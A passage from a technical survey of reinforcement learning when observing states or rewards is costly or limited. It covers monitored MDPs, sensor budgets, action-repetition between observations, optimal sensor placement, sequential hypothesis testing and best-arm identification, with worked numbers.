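The main test, Bottleneck, is a grid with a chest worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and some cells whose rewards the agent can never see. A button turns on monitoring, which subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward at each step. In one version, the monitor then shows all the other rewards. In another, it shows each with a probability of 5%, so the agent loses 4 on average to see a given reward once. The algorithm learned the minimax-optimal policy in both versions over 30 runs, though much more slowly in the second. When the agent knew in advance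 how the monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps.

Directed exploration kept visiting the cells with invisible rewards because its estimates for them started near zero and never changed. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would also converge to the minimax-optimal policy if these estimates started at −10. When they gave it this starting value in further Bottleneck tests, their own algorithm still learned faster. In the 48 earlier settings, where every reward is visible in some situation, their algorithm did better in 43 and about equally well in 5.

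Further tests removed parts of the algorithm. Without pessimism, the agent visited the invisible cells forever. With pessimism but no observe episodes, it succeeded when the monitor was reliable and failed when it worked only 5% of the time.

In Bottleneck, the invisible rewards are −10, so the pessimistic guess is correct. The experiments therefore show that the agent can learn to be pessimistic, but they don't measure how much reward it would lose by being pessimistic if the invisible cells were harmless or valuable.

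### Guessing unseen rewards from similar ones

A person who had learned to water plants in one half of a room would probably water them in the other half too. An agent that stores rewards in a table cannot make this inference, because the table treats every state separately. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) replaced the table with a neural network and tested the network on a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for overwatering, and loses 0.2 for wetting the floor.

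When the robot could ask to see its reward at a penalty of 0.2, it soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible return. The two simplest ways to handle the empty signal failed here too. An agent that treated the signal as zero kept asking at every step, and one that skipped the update when the signal was empty asked whenever it watered.

In a second test, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. It learned to water plants in both halves and earned about the same in each. By the definition above, the agent could not know that any policy for this task was optimal, because plants on the right might need different treatment. A minimax agent would assume the lowest reward for everything it did on the right, so it would not water the plants there.

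The same ability to generalise caused a failure when cacti stood in the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus gave a reward of −1, but the robot never saw this penalty and watered cacti about as often as plants, even though the two looked different in its input. In the journal version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) divide the network's average squared error on invisible rewards by its error on visible ones. The ratio was 1.004 in the room with only plants and over two billion with cacti. The second ratio is so large mainly because the error on visible rewards was almost zero, since predicting 1 instead of −1 gives a squared error of only 4.

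To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. They repeatedly drew ten of these networks and improved the policy using the one that gave it the lowest value. In a garden with new kinds of plants in the unmonitored half, a robot with an ordinary reward network watered one new kind 4.0 times per episode on average, though this varied greatly between runs. The cautious robot watered it about a fifth as often, and watered familiar plants 16% to 29% more. These counts show that the robot became more careful with unfamiliar plants, but not whether it earned more reward as a result.

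This kind of caution depends on the networks making different predictions. If all ten wrongly predict that watering an unfamiliar plant will help, even the lowest prediction will favor watering it.

### Why a known reward needs no second look

The best policy for the button grid never gives up reward to get information, because an agent that knows the reward function can calculate its average reward from the state and action. Parisi and colleagues point out that the definition of the optimal policy does not include the rule for what the monitor shows. What the agent sees on the monitor therefore doesn't affect its choices, although the monitor's own rewards still do. The agent may leave a monitor on if the switch is too far away.

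In an ACNO-MDP, by contrast, giving up reward to observe the state can remain worthwhile indefinitely, because each random transition can make the last observation out of date. Observing the reward in a monitored MDP only helps the agent learn the model, while observing the state can also guide its next action.

The 3 × 3 grid has 36 combinations of cell and move, so if the rewards are not random, the agent can learn all of them permanently from 36 observations. By contrast, in the small act-then-measure test where the agent can go back from a bad state, the best policy looks at the state 1.25 times per episode when the penalty for looking is small, so it passes 36 observations after 29 episodes and still has to keep looking.

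This contrast depends on a fixed reward function, which Parisi and colleagues assume. Suppose instead that one of two routes is better, and each day there is a 2% chance that the other becomes better. The route that was better at the last look is still better with probability $(1+0.96^n)/2$ after $n$ days, which is 0.83 after 10 days and 0.62 after 35. The agent therefore has to look again from time to time, because the current reward function is a hidden state that changes.

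A reward can also give the agent information about a state it cannot see. In HeartSteps, the user's commitment is both the hidden state and the reward, so a survey that reveals one reveals the other. Even an agent that knew exactly how commitment changes could use the answer to decide whether to send a suggestion. Parisi and colleagues mention a combined model, the Mon-POMDP, in which both states and rewards may be hidden, but do not develop it. Seeing rewards can also remain useful if the task depends on the total collected so far, which is then part of the state. For example, the agent may be allowed to stop once it reaches a target.

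In a large world, the agent may also never finish learning the reward function. The watering task has more than $10^{21}$ states, so the robot has to generalize from similar states, and each new kind of plant can give it a reason to ask again.

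## Limited budgets and the least measuring that suffices

In most of the models so far, an agent can take any number of measurements, with a penalty for each. The health worker who can make only $k$ calls a day is an exception. A battery or a radio channel can impose the same kind of budget, which the agent cannot exceed however valuable the next measurement would be. Papers on such problems use "constrained" loosely, so one has to check the objective to see whether a model limits measurements or only penalizes them.

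### When a price can replace a budget

The small act-then-measure test in which the agent can go back from a bad state shows how the two are related. Without discounting, an agent that never looks earns 0.8 per episode. An agent that looks and goes back when necessary earns 1 before measurement costs, and looks 1.25 times on average.

Suppose that looks are free but the agent may take only $B$ of them per episode on average. The usual approach is to attach a price $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, to the budget and maximise

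$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{looks}]-B\big).$$

For a given $\lambda$, the term $\lambda B$ is constant, so the agent chooses as if each look carried a penalty of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 0.16, the agent looks, which is the right policy for a budget of 1.25. If $\lambda$ is above 0.16, it never looks, which is the right policy for a budget of 0.

With a budget of 0.5 looks per episode, a price below 0.16 leads to too many looks and a price above it leads to none. At exactly 0.16 the two policies are equally good, so the agent can choose between them at random before each episode, using the looking policy with probability 0.4. It then looks 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5 times on average and earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. No policy within the budget does better. At a price of 0.16, no policy earns more than 0.8 after subtracting the price of its looks, so a policy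 that averages at most 0.5 looks earns at most 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.88 before the subtraction. Without randomness, the agent could earn only 0.8 within the budget, because it must decide on its first look before it has learned anything and therefore looks either never or at least once per episode.

If the budget limits every episode rather than the average, the agent can count its remaining looks as part of the state and does not need to randomize. With one look per episode, if it finds the bad state, it goes back and then acts without looking again. This policy earns 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 on average. Under an average budget of 1.25 looks, the agent would look more than once in a fifth of all episodes.

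*Human-Centric Active Perception for Autonomous Observation* (2020) sets up one planning problem in two ways. The first gives a cost a weight of 0.22 or 0.26 in the objective, and the second caps that cost's expected total at 20 or 40. A linear programme solves the second version by finding how often the agent should take each action in each state, and those frequencies can describe a randomised policy.

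*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives figures for a POMDP with a true limit, though the limit is on a cost other than measuring. With expected cost limited to 0.692, the approximately best plan earned a reward of 3.426 at a cost of 0.684. Without the limit, the agent earned 3.898 at a cost of 1.302, so each extra unit of cost added about 0.76 in reward. An agent that could see the state would earn 4.162 under the same limit, so perfect sensing is worth about 0.74 in reward.

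### Choosing sensors for the present step

In *Online Active Perception for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Limited Budget*, Ghasemi and Topcu (2019) set a strict budget for each step. A robot computes a POMDP policy in advance, assuming it has only its own sensor. Once it is moving, it can also ask nearby drones where it is. Each request uses part of that step's budget, and unused budget does not carry over.

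With $n$ sources there are $2^n$ possible sets, so the robot chooses greedily:

1. For each remaining source, it calculates how much the source would lower the entropy of its belief on average, given the sources already chosen, and divides this by the cost.
2. It takes the source with the highest ratio, adds it if it fits the budget and discards it otherwise.
3. It repeats these steps until no sources are left.
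4. It compares the resulting set with the single most informative source it can afford, and uses the better of the two.

The last step guards against choosing a source that uses little of the budget but leaves too little for a much better one. Suppose the budget is 10, one source uses 1 and yields 0.2 bits, and another uses 10 and yields 1 bit. The first has the higher ratio of bits to budget used, but after choosing it the robot has only 9 left and can't use the second.

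Ghasemi and Topcu prove that this method achieves at least $1-1/\sqrt e$, or about 39%, of the entropy reduction of the best set of sources within the budget. The proof requires the sources' errors to be independent given the state and the last action. Entropy reduction then has diminishing returns, meaning a source adds less the more sources the robot has already used.

Reward does not have this property, since only the second 70% test in the two-state bet added any value. Selecting by entropy can also go wrong when the algorithm makes only one choice. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in any cell of a 2 × 2 grid, and only its column matters for its next move. One drone can tell it the row and another the column. Each provides one bit, so the algorithm may choose the drone that reports the row.

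Ghasemi and Topcu try to close this gap by bounding how far the greedy belief can be from the belief after the best selection, and from that how much reward the robot can lose. The same grid is a counterexample to their first bound. The belief after learning the row and the belief after learning the column differ by 1 in total, but the bound allows at most 0.92. The proof applies a Pythagorean theorem for probability distributions that does not hold for two arbitrary updated beliefs. The bound on lost reward relies on this step. It would be loose even if the step were valid, because with a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards of up to 10, it multiplies the distance between beliefs by 200.

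The experiment used an 8 × 8 grid with a reward of 10 at the goal, −5 in obstacle cells and −1 elsewhere. The robot's moves succeeded with probability 0.7, and its own sensor was right half the time. Twelve drones patrolled the grid, each seeing a 3 × 3 area, and the robot could consult one or two per step. Over 50 runs per method, greedy selection had the highest average reward and avoided obstacles best, followed by random selection and then by no drones. Random selection is a weak baseline because a drone sees at most 9 of the 64 cells. Ghasemi and Topcu did not test a method that chooses drones by their effect on reward.

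### Repeating one action until the next look

A robot can also take fewer measurements by deciding how long to act before it looks again. *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn, 2023) describes an agent called DMSOA that does this with two neural networks. The first chooses a control action from the latest observation. The second uses the observation and the chosen action to select a number $k$. The agent then performs the action $k$ times and sees only the final state.

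DMSOA measures the state after every run of steps taken without measuring, so it never has to choose an action based on an old state, unlike the earlier agent that receives the last measured state with a "stale" flag.

DMSOA does not limit the number of measurements. The agent receives the ordinary reward for each measured step and a bonus instead for each unmeasured one, whereas in a monitored MDP unseen rewards still count. In CartPole, a measured step earns 1 and an unmeasured one earns 1.1, so each measurement reduces the reward by 0.1 as long as the pole stays up.

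Bellinger and colleagues trained DMSOA and the flag-based agent 20 times on each task. The table shows the share of steps on which each agent measured after training.

| Task | DMSOA | Flag-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 44% | 73% |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | 69% | 49% |
| Lunar Lander | 39% | 75% |

DMSOA kept the pole up longer, swung up the arm faster and landed more often. Its best CartPole policy repeated each action three times before measuring. But on Acrobot it measured a larger share of steps, so it would have used fewer measurements in total only if its episodes were less than about 71% as long. The flag-based agent often stopped measuring once it predicted success. In the video game Pong, it generally lost the point when that prediction was wrong.

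The lunar landing task shows a drawback of the bonus. The flag-based agent scored slightly higher although it landed less often, because it stayed in the air longer and collected more bonuses.

Requiring the agent to repeat one action until it looks again also rules out some good plans. In Kapoor and Nair's two-state example, with a penalty of 0.25 per look, the best plan from state 1 switches from Blue to Red before the first look, for a total penalty of 0.237. Under the requirement, the lowest total penalty from state 1 rises to 0.441, because the agent has to look before it can switch to Red. From state 0, where the best plan uses only Red, the total rises only from 0.350 to 0.376.

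In return, planning becomes much easier. Reisinger and Tam's *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (2022) describes a model in which each observation carries a penalty and the agent keeps its action fixed between observations. Its belief then depends only on the last state it observed, the action it is taking and the number of steps since that observation. With 716 states, 25 actions and at most three steps without an observation, there are 716 × (1 + 25 × 3) = 54,416 possible beliefs, compared with more than 11 million when the agent can change its action freely.

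Let $b_n$ be the belief after $n$ repetitions of $a$. The best value then satisfies

$$v(s,a,n)=\max\Big\{\sum_{s'}b_n(s')R(s',a)+\gamma\,v(s,a,n+1),\;\; -c+\sum_{s'}b_n(s')\max_{a'}\big[R(s',a')+\gamma\,v(s',a',1)\big]\Big\}.$$

The agent can either continue with the same action or make a costly observation and choose again. The journal version, *Markov Decision Processes with Observation Costs*, treats such conditions as a system of "quasi-variational inequalities", in which the value function can't fall below the value of observing, which itself depends on the value function. Reisinger and Tam also cover the case where the agent must learn the model's parameters from these observations.

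### Looking in continuous time

When time is continuous, the agent can choose any waiting time. In *Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes with Controlled Observations* (2019), it chooses the time of its next look and a path of control values to follow until then, so it can change its action without looking. The objective includes a term for the length of each wait. The problem reduces to an ordinary MDP with one step per look, where each "action" is a waiting time together with a path.

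Treven and co-authors' *When to Sense and Control?* (2024) applies reinforcement learning to this kind of problem under the name TaCoS. *Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (2025) builds on a version with a fixed penalty for every interaction, whether the agent senses or changes its control. It adds an exploration method that favours uncertain actions and tests the combination on tasks including a simulated radio-controlled car. It reports that the agent interacts less often without needing more data to learn.

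Adaptive timing may also help an agent learn the model. *Instance-Dependent Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) argues that evenly spaced measurements work poorly for many continuous-time problems, and that the best schedule depends on the problem's difficulty.

### A constraint that is really a price

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) call the model in *OCMDP* an "observation-constrained" MDP, but its objective is the discounted reward minus the cost of observations, with no limit on either. At each step, the agent first chooses which parts of the state to observe and then picks a control action. With six variables and four control actions, it has 2⁶ × 4 = 256 combinations to choose from.

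To make the problem manageable, Wang and colleagues train two policies in turn. They first train the control policy to earn reward while holding the observation policy fixed. Then they hold the control policy fixed and train the observation policy to minimise the observation cost plus a penalty for errors in the estimated state. Because this penalty applies even to errors that don't affect the agent's actions, the agent may make observations it doesn't need.

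Training the policies in turn can also get stuck. In the two-state bet, an agent that never looks should always bet on A, but then looking is a waste because it won't change the bet. Neither policy can improve alone, so the agent keeps earning 0.8, even if looking costs only 0.01 and the agent could earn 0.99 by looking and betting accordingly. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by starting with an observation policy that gathers a lot of information regardless of cost. They describe the outcome as a locally optimal pair of policies.

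Wang and colleagues tested the method on HeartPole, a simulator in which a worker can drink coffee, drink beer, sleep or do nothing. Work adds to the reward, a heart attack subtracts 100, and observing each variable subtracts 0.05. The method obtained about 75% more reward than the best of three general-purpose learning algorithms, 80% more than a version that always observed, and 90% more than one that never did. They did not compare it with other methods designed for problems where observing reduces the reward.

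### Which sensors are needed at all

A designer may have to choose the sensors before the agent starts. Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024), in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, call this the optimal observability problem. Given an MDP, a budget $B$ and a threshold $\tau$, they ask whether one can assign at most $B$ different observations to the states so that the agent reaches its goal at an expected cost of at most $\tau$. (They call this cost a "reward" but minimise it.) The budget is a hard limit on the design of the sensors, not on how often the agent uses them.

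In their first example, the agent starts at random on a 3 × 3 grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. If it always knows where it is, it needs 2.25 steps on average. Two sensors, in the other two cells of the right-hand column, are enough to match that average. The agent moves right when it detects no sensor and down when it detects one.

Konsta and colleagues prove that the general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Earlier work had shown that it is undecidable whether a POMDP has a policy that meets a given threshold. They turn any such question into an observability problem by building an MDP in which only the POMDP's original observations work. Each action is labeled with one observation, and an action with the wrong label leads to a state with infinite cost. Additional starting states force the designer to keep all the observations distinct.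 An algorithm for the observability problem would therefore also answer the undecidable POMDP question.

The problem becomes decidable if the agent acts only on its latest observation. If the agent also cannot randomise, the problem is NP-complete, meaning a proposed solution is quick to check but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. If the agent can randomise, a computer can solve the problem using memory polynomial in the problem's size.

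For an agent without memory or randomness, the smallest number of observations that preserves the best possible performance is the smallest number of different actions that any optimal policy uses, because the agent needs to know only which action to take. An agent with four actions therefore never needs more than four observations. It may need many more sensors if each one can identify only one location. On a line of 61 squares with the goal in the middle, two observations are enough, one for each side, but the agent needs 30 such sensors.

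Which states the observations distinguish matters as much as how many observations there are. The table compares agents that have two observations each on a line of five squares, where the goal is in the middle and moves succeed half the time.

| What the agent observes | Memory | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|
| Its side of the goal | None | 3 |
| Its distance from the goal | Yes | About 4.7 |
| Its distance from the goal | None, chooses at random | 10 |
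| Its distance from the goal | None, never random | Infinite |

(Konsta and colleagues give 4 for the first row, but that is the figure for an agent that starts on an outer square.)

Memory can partly replace sensors, so the decidable versions may require more sensors than an agent needs. On the 3 × 3 grid, an agent that remembers its moves but has no sensors can reach the goal in 2.875 steps on average by going right, down, right and down.

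### Finding the sensors by computer

To solve the decidable versions, Konsta and colleagues write the Bellman equations, treating the observations and action probabilities as unknowns. They give these equations to Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical and arithmetic conditions. Z3 found suitable observations for a 20 × 20 grid in 19 seconds, whereas trying every possibility failed even on lines longer than nine squares.

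Looser thresholds often slowed the solver, although they allow more solutions. On a line of seven squares, the solver took 0.08 seconds at the optimal threshold of 2 and 15 seconds at 4.5. It ran out of time at 4.75 and 5.5, but took less than 0.1 seconds again at 5.75. Konsta and colleagues suspect that loosening the threshold enlarges the search space before it makes solutions easy to find.

Zvizdenco, Bosquetti and colleagues (2026) sped up this approach in *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains*. They represent yes-or-no choices as logical variables instead of numbers. They also replace each Bellman equation with an inequality, so the solver only needs to find an upper bound on the expected cost. If that bound is below the threshold, the true cost is too. They report running about a thousand times faster and solving problems with up to 77 times as many states. A further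 method, which uses a heuristic to search through possible observations, is about 1,000 times faster again and handles problems about 100 times larger still.

The gains vary between problems. For an agent that can randomise, the solving time for a line of 249 squares fell from 19 to 0.27 seconds, but the time for the 20 × 20 grid rose from 19 to 31 seconds. The old and new times come from different computers. With a threshold of twice the optimum, the improved solver still failed to finish within three minutes on most of the listed problems where the agent can randomise.

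## Choosing experiments to decide between hypotheses

The agents so far act on a changing world, and most of them measure so that they can act better. In hypothesis testing, every action is an experiment. One of several hypotheses is true and stays true, and the agent runs experiments until it is ready to say which one. Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, treat this as a POMDP whose hidden state never changes. The agent tries to minimise

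$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of tests}]+L\cdot P(\text{wrong answer}),$$

where $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, measured in tests. Because the truth is fixed, old results never go out of date. Gathering information is harder when the state changes during sensing, as Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs*.

### When to stop testing

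In the simplest case, the agent has two hypotheses and a single test it can repeat, so it only has to decide when to stop. Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s, for quality control in factories, with the sequential probability ratio test. After each result, the agent updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the results so far under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. It accepts the first hypothesis if the ratio reaches an upper limit, accepts the second if the ratio falls to a lower limit, and otherwise keeps testing.

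Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start and the test is right 70% of the time, whichever is true. Each result multiplies or divides the ratio of their probabilities by 7/3. An agent that wants to be 99% sure needs one hypothesis to be at least 99 times as likely as the other. A lead of five results makes it only 69 times as likely, so the agent stops at a lead of six, which makes it 161 times as likely. This takes 14.8 tests on average and gives a wrong answer 0.6% of the time. If the agent fixed the number of tests in advance and went with the majority, it would need 31 to get the error below 1%.

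Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that the sequential probability ratio test needs no more observations on average than any other test with error probabilities at least as low, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

### How much each test contributes

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how quickly a test separates two hypotheses. If a result $x$ has probability $P(x)$ under the true hypothesis and $Q(x)$ under the false one, the divergence is

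$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Suppose one test adds $D$ on average to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of the true hypothesis. To reduce the probability of error to $\delta$, the logarithm has to reach about $\ln(1/\delta)$, which takes about $\ln(1/\delta)/D$ tests.

For a test that is wrong with probability $p$ under either hypothesis, $D=(1-2p)\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. $D$ is 0.34 for a test that is right 70% of the time and 1.76 for one that is right 90% of the time. For an error of $\delta = 1\%$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 4.6. The table compares the formula with the exact averages.

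| Accuracy of the test | Formula | Sequential test, stopping at 99% certainty | Number fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 13.6 | 14.8 | 31 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5 |

The formula underestimates the average number of tests because the ratio moves in jumps and overshoots the limit. With the 90% test, a lead of two makes the agent only 98.8% sure, so it needs a lead of three, which makes it 99.9% sure. The overshoot matters less when the agent needs more evidence. For an error rate of one in a million, the formula gives 7.9 tests and the true average is 8.75.

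### Chernoff's rule for choosing an experiment

In 1959, Herman Chernoff extended the problem to agents that can choose among different experiments. The best choice can depend on which hypothesis is true, because the divergence is not symmetric. Suppose a machine is either faulty or sound. An alarm test gives a signal half the time if the machine is faulty and 1% of the time if it is sound. An all-clear test gives a signal half the time if the machine is sound and 1% of the time if it is faulty. If the machine is faulty, the alarm test has a divergence of 1.61 and the all-clear test 0.64, so the formula gives 2.9 alarm tests or 7.2 all-clear tests. If the machine is sound, the figures are reversed.

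The agent doesn't know which case it is in, so it acts as if its leading hypothesis were true. Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, gives the general rule. If hypothesis $i$ leads, the agent chooses its next experiment at random, using the probabilities $\lambda_a$ that achieve

$$\max_{\lambda}\min_{j\neq i}\sum_a\lambda_a D(P_i^a\|P_j^a),$$

where $P_i^a$ is the distribution of results from experiment $a$ if hypothesis $i$ is true. The minimum picks out the rival that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum finds the mix of experiments that rules it out fastest.

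For example, suppose a machine is sound, has a bad pump or has a bad valve. The pump test separates a bad pump from the other two possibilities with a divergence of 1, and the valve test separates a bad valve from the other two with a divergence of 0.5. If "sound" is the leading hypothesis, the agent should use the pump test a third of the time and the valve test two thirds of the time. Evidence against each alternative then accumulates at a rate of 1/3 per test, so the agent needs about 14 tests for an error of 1%. If "bad pump" is the leading hypothesis, the pump test alone provides evidence against both alternatives at a rate of 1 per test, so about 5 tests are enough.

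The agent stops testing when the probability that its leading hypothesis is wrong falls to about the cost of one test divided by the penalty for a wrong answer. Chernoff proved that as the cost of a test shrinks relative to that penalty, the ratio of this procedure's total cost to the lowest possible cost approaches 1. His proof covered finitely many hypotheses, and *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (Albert, 1961) extended it to infinitely many.

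Chernoff called the method "very coarse" for moderate numbers of tests. It treats a leading hypothesis the same way whether few or many results support it, so it can waste its first experiments. The theory also fails when the hypotheses border on each other. For example, if the question is whether one drug works better than another, the difference between them can be arbitrarily small, and the divergence approaches zero as that difference shrinks.

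*A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* (Meeter, Pirie and Blot, 1968) compared the procedure with one by Box and Hill. Box and Hill's method chooses the experiment with the largest expected fall in entropy, which it estimates with an upper bound. Chernoff reports that this method did better at error rates of around 5% on two problems, one of them finding the odd coin in a group. But it looks only one experiment ahead, and in general it is not optimal even as the cost of each test becomes very small.

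### Searching among many hypotheses

Naghshvar and Javidi approach the problem through dynamic programming. If $b_j$ is the agent's belief in hypothesis $j$, the lowest expected cost satisfies

$$V(b)=\min\Big\{1+\min_a\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b^{a,o}),\;\;\min_j(1-b_j)L\Big\}.$$

The agent either runs one more test or stops and names the likeliest hypothesis. It should certainly stop once the expected penalty for an error, $(1-b_j)L$, is no more than the penalty for running another test. Solving the whole equation is rarely practical, so Naghshvar and Javidi derive upper and lower bounds on $V$.

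They mainly criticize Chernoff's analysis for keeping the number of hypotheses fixed. Suppose an object is in one of 1,024 places. The agent can inspect any set of places at once to learn whether the object is among them, and the answer is wrong 10% of the time. Under Chernoff's rule, the agent inspects only the most likely place each time. It would need more than 500 inspections on average, because it would have to check about half the places before reaching the right one.

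An inspection that covers half the probability yields 0.53 bits. Identifying one of 1,024 places takes 10 bits, so about 19 such inspections are enough to find a strong candidate. About 3 more inspections of that place alone then reduce the error to 1%. Chernoff's rule is still asymptotically optimal because the number of places is fixed, so the 500 inspections become a negligible share of the total as the agent requires more certainty.

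Naghshvar and Javidi's policy has these two phases. It inspects random sets of places until one place has a probability above a threshold of more than one half, and then tests that place. They prove that if the error rate doesn't depend on how many places the agent inspects at once, the policy is asymptotically optimal as both the number of places and the penalty for errors grow. For other kinds of noise, a gap remains between their bounds. They also show that when there are very many places and the penalty is below the number of inspections needed to find a candidate, the agent should just guess.

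The two-phase approach also removes the requirement in Chernoff's original proof that every experiment distinguish every pair of hypotheses. A search for an object doesn't meet this requirement, because inspecting place 3 can't tell the agent whether the object is in place 1 or place 2.

### Finding the best arm

Best-arm identification is the bandit version of this problem. Each experiment is a draw from an arm, and the agent must name the arm with the highest average reward. The rewards it collects along the way don't count. In the fixed-budget setting, the agent has a set number of draws and tries to minimize the probability of error. In the fixed-confidence setting, it must keep this probability below $\delta$ and tries to use as few draws as possible.

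Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, proved that if one arm is strictly best, the expected number of draws is at least

$$T^*(\mu)\,(1-2\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta},\qquad \frac{1}{T^*(\mu)}=\max_w\min_{\lambda}\sum_a w_a\,d(\mu_a,\lambda_a).$$

Here $\mu_a$ is the true average of arm $a$, $w_a$ is its share of the draws, and $d$ is the divergence between the reward distributions of arms with the given averages. The minimum is over all sets of averages $\lambda$ for which a different arm would be best. The formula has the same structure as Chernoff's, with sets of averages in place of a list of hypotheses.

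In one of Garivier and Kaufmann's examples, four arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.50, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.40, and otherwise give nothing. The best shares of draws are 41.7%, 39.0%, 13.6% and 5.7%. The second arm gets almost as many draws as the first because the two are hard to tell apart, while a few draws are enough to rule out the last. By the same formula, an agent that drew all four equally often would need about 60% more draws.

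The agent doesn't know the averages, so it can't calculate these shares in advance. Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, Track-and-Stop, estimates them as it goes:

1. If any arm has had fewer than about $\sqrt t$ of the first $t$ draws, the agent draws the least-sampled arm. Otherwise, a few unlucky results could make it abandon a good arm.
2. If not, it calculates the best shares for its current estimates and draws the arm that is furthest behind its share.
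3. It compares the leading arm with each rival, using a likelihood ratio, and stops when the evidence against every rival exceeds a threshold.

With $K$ arms and rewards of 0 or 1, a threshold of $\ln(2t(K-1)/\delta)$ keeps the probability of error below $\delta$, however the agent chooses its draws. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the ratio of the expected number of draws to the lower bound approaches 1.

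For the four arms and an error of 10%, Track-and-Stop used 4,052 draws on average, while two older methods used 8,437 and 9,590. The lower bound is about 1,740, so the algorithm still used more than twice the bound at this error level. Much of its advantage came from using a likelihood ratio to weigh evidence, since a simpler method that uses the same ratio to eliminate arms one by one needed 4,516 draws.

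### Why earning reward is a poor way to identify the best arm

An agent maximizing reward should play inferior arms as little as possible. Over $T$ rounds, a policy with the lowest possible long-run regret plays the 0.45 arm about $\ln T/0.005$ times, where 0.005 is the divergence between that arm and the best one. Multiplying the number of plays by the divergence gives about $\ln T$ of evidence that the arm is not the best, which corresponds to an error probability of about $1/T$. The agent would need about a million rounds to reduce this probability to one in a million.

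If the agent divides its draws among the arms in the proportions best for identification, about 13,700 draws are enough, but 58% of them go to inferior arms and the agent loses about 475 in reward. The reward-earning policy loses only about 305 over its million rounds. These figures are rough because both formulas are asymptotic, but they show why a single policy can't be best for both identification and earning reward.

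Later work has filled some gaps in the theory. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) proves a tighter lower bound for problems in which several arms tie for best, and modifies Track-and-Stop to reach it. *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification* (2024) describes newer algorithms with guarantees that do not depend on $\delta$ approaching zero. *Open Problem* (2023) presents optimal identification with a fixed budget as unsolved.

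### When only some differences matter

An agent may not need to know exactly which hypothesis is true. Suppose a unit is either sound or has one of seven faults, and a mechanic would replace the whole unit for any of them. Identifying the exact condition takes at least three yes-or-no tests in the worst case, even if the tests are always right. But a single test for whether the unit has any fault is enough to decide whether to replace it.

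Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Certified Task-Conditioned Active Observability*, give each hypothesis a task label, such as "replace" or "keep", and ask the agent only for the label. The agent must give a wrong label with probability at most $\alpha$ and abstain with probability at most $\beta$, whichever hypothesis is true. Subject to these limits, it minimises the worst-case expected cost of its experiments. Experiments may change the system, but the agent knows how each one affects it.

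If there is no noise, the cost $D(S)$ of finding the label for a set of candidates $S$ is zero when all of them share a label. Otherwise it is

$$D(S)=\min_a\Big\{c(a)+\max_y D(S_{a,y})\Big\},$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost of experiment $a$ and $S_{a,y}$ contains the candidates that would produce result $y$. The proof is sound, because every error-free policy corresponds to a tree of experiments that ends only when all the remaining candidates share a label.

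Zhang and Xu also prove that the agent can merge some hypotheses without changing the minimum cost. Their rule merges two hypotheses only if they have the same label and no experiment can tell them apart. It wouldn't merge the mechanic's seven faults if some test could distinguish them. Merging therefore saves memory but no experiments. The agent saves experiments by stopping as soon as the remaining hypotheses share a label.

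With noise, the paper gives only a lower and an upper bound, so the method is "provably minimal" only in the noiseless case. The lower bound is calculated for one pair of hypotheses at a time, assuming the best experiment for that pair. In the pump and valve example, with a separate label for each condition, this bound is about 9 tests, while Chernoff's formula gives about 14 because the agent has to rule out both faults. The upper bound adds up the error limits of the tests along each path through the tree. Zhang and Xu call the gap between the two bounds the main open problem.

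The treatment of abstention is also weaker than it sounds, because the theory doesn't describe an agent that abstains only when the evidence can't decide between the hypotheses. If two hypotheses with different labels look the same in every experiment, the paper proves that no agent can meet the limits when $2\alpha+\beta<1$. Setting $\beta$ to 1 would allow the agent to abstain in such cases, but then an agent that always abstained without running any experiments would also satisfy the definition. For the algorithm that Zhang and Xu tested, the safety theorem limits wrong answers but not abstentions.

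The experiments used simulated systems with 24 binary variables. On 72 tasks, all six versions of the algorithm gave the right answer. The version that prepared its full list of candidates at the start needed 104 sensor readings on average. The others needed 86 to 89 because they checked the expected state first. Zhang and Xu did not measure how many readings an agent saves by identifying only the label instead of the exact state.

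In a further 2,000 runs, a version that kept only the most plausible candidates was right 1,999 times and abstained once. That result rules out only error rates above about 0.15%. The error limit in the 72-task test was one in two million, so only the proof supports that level of safety, and it assumes that the agent has an accurate model of the system.

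## Choosing tests before a diagnosis or prediction

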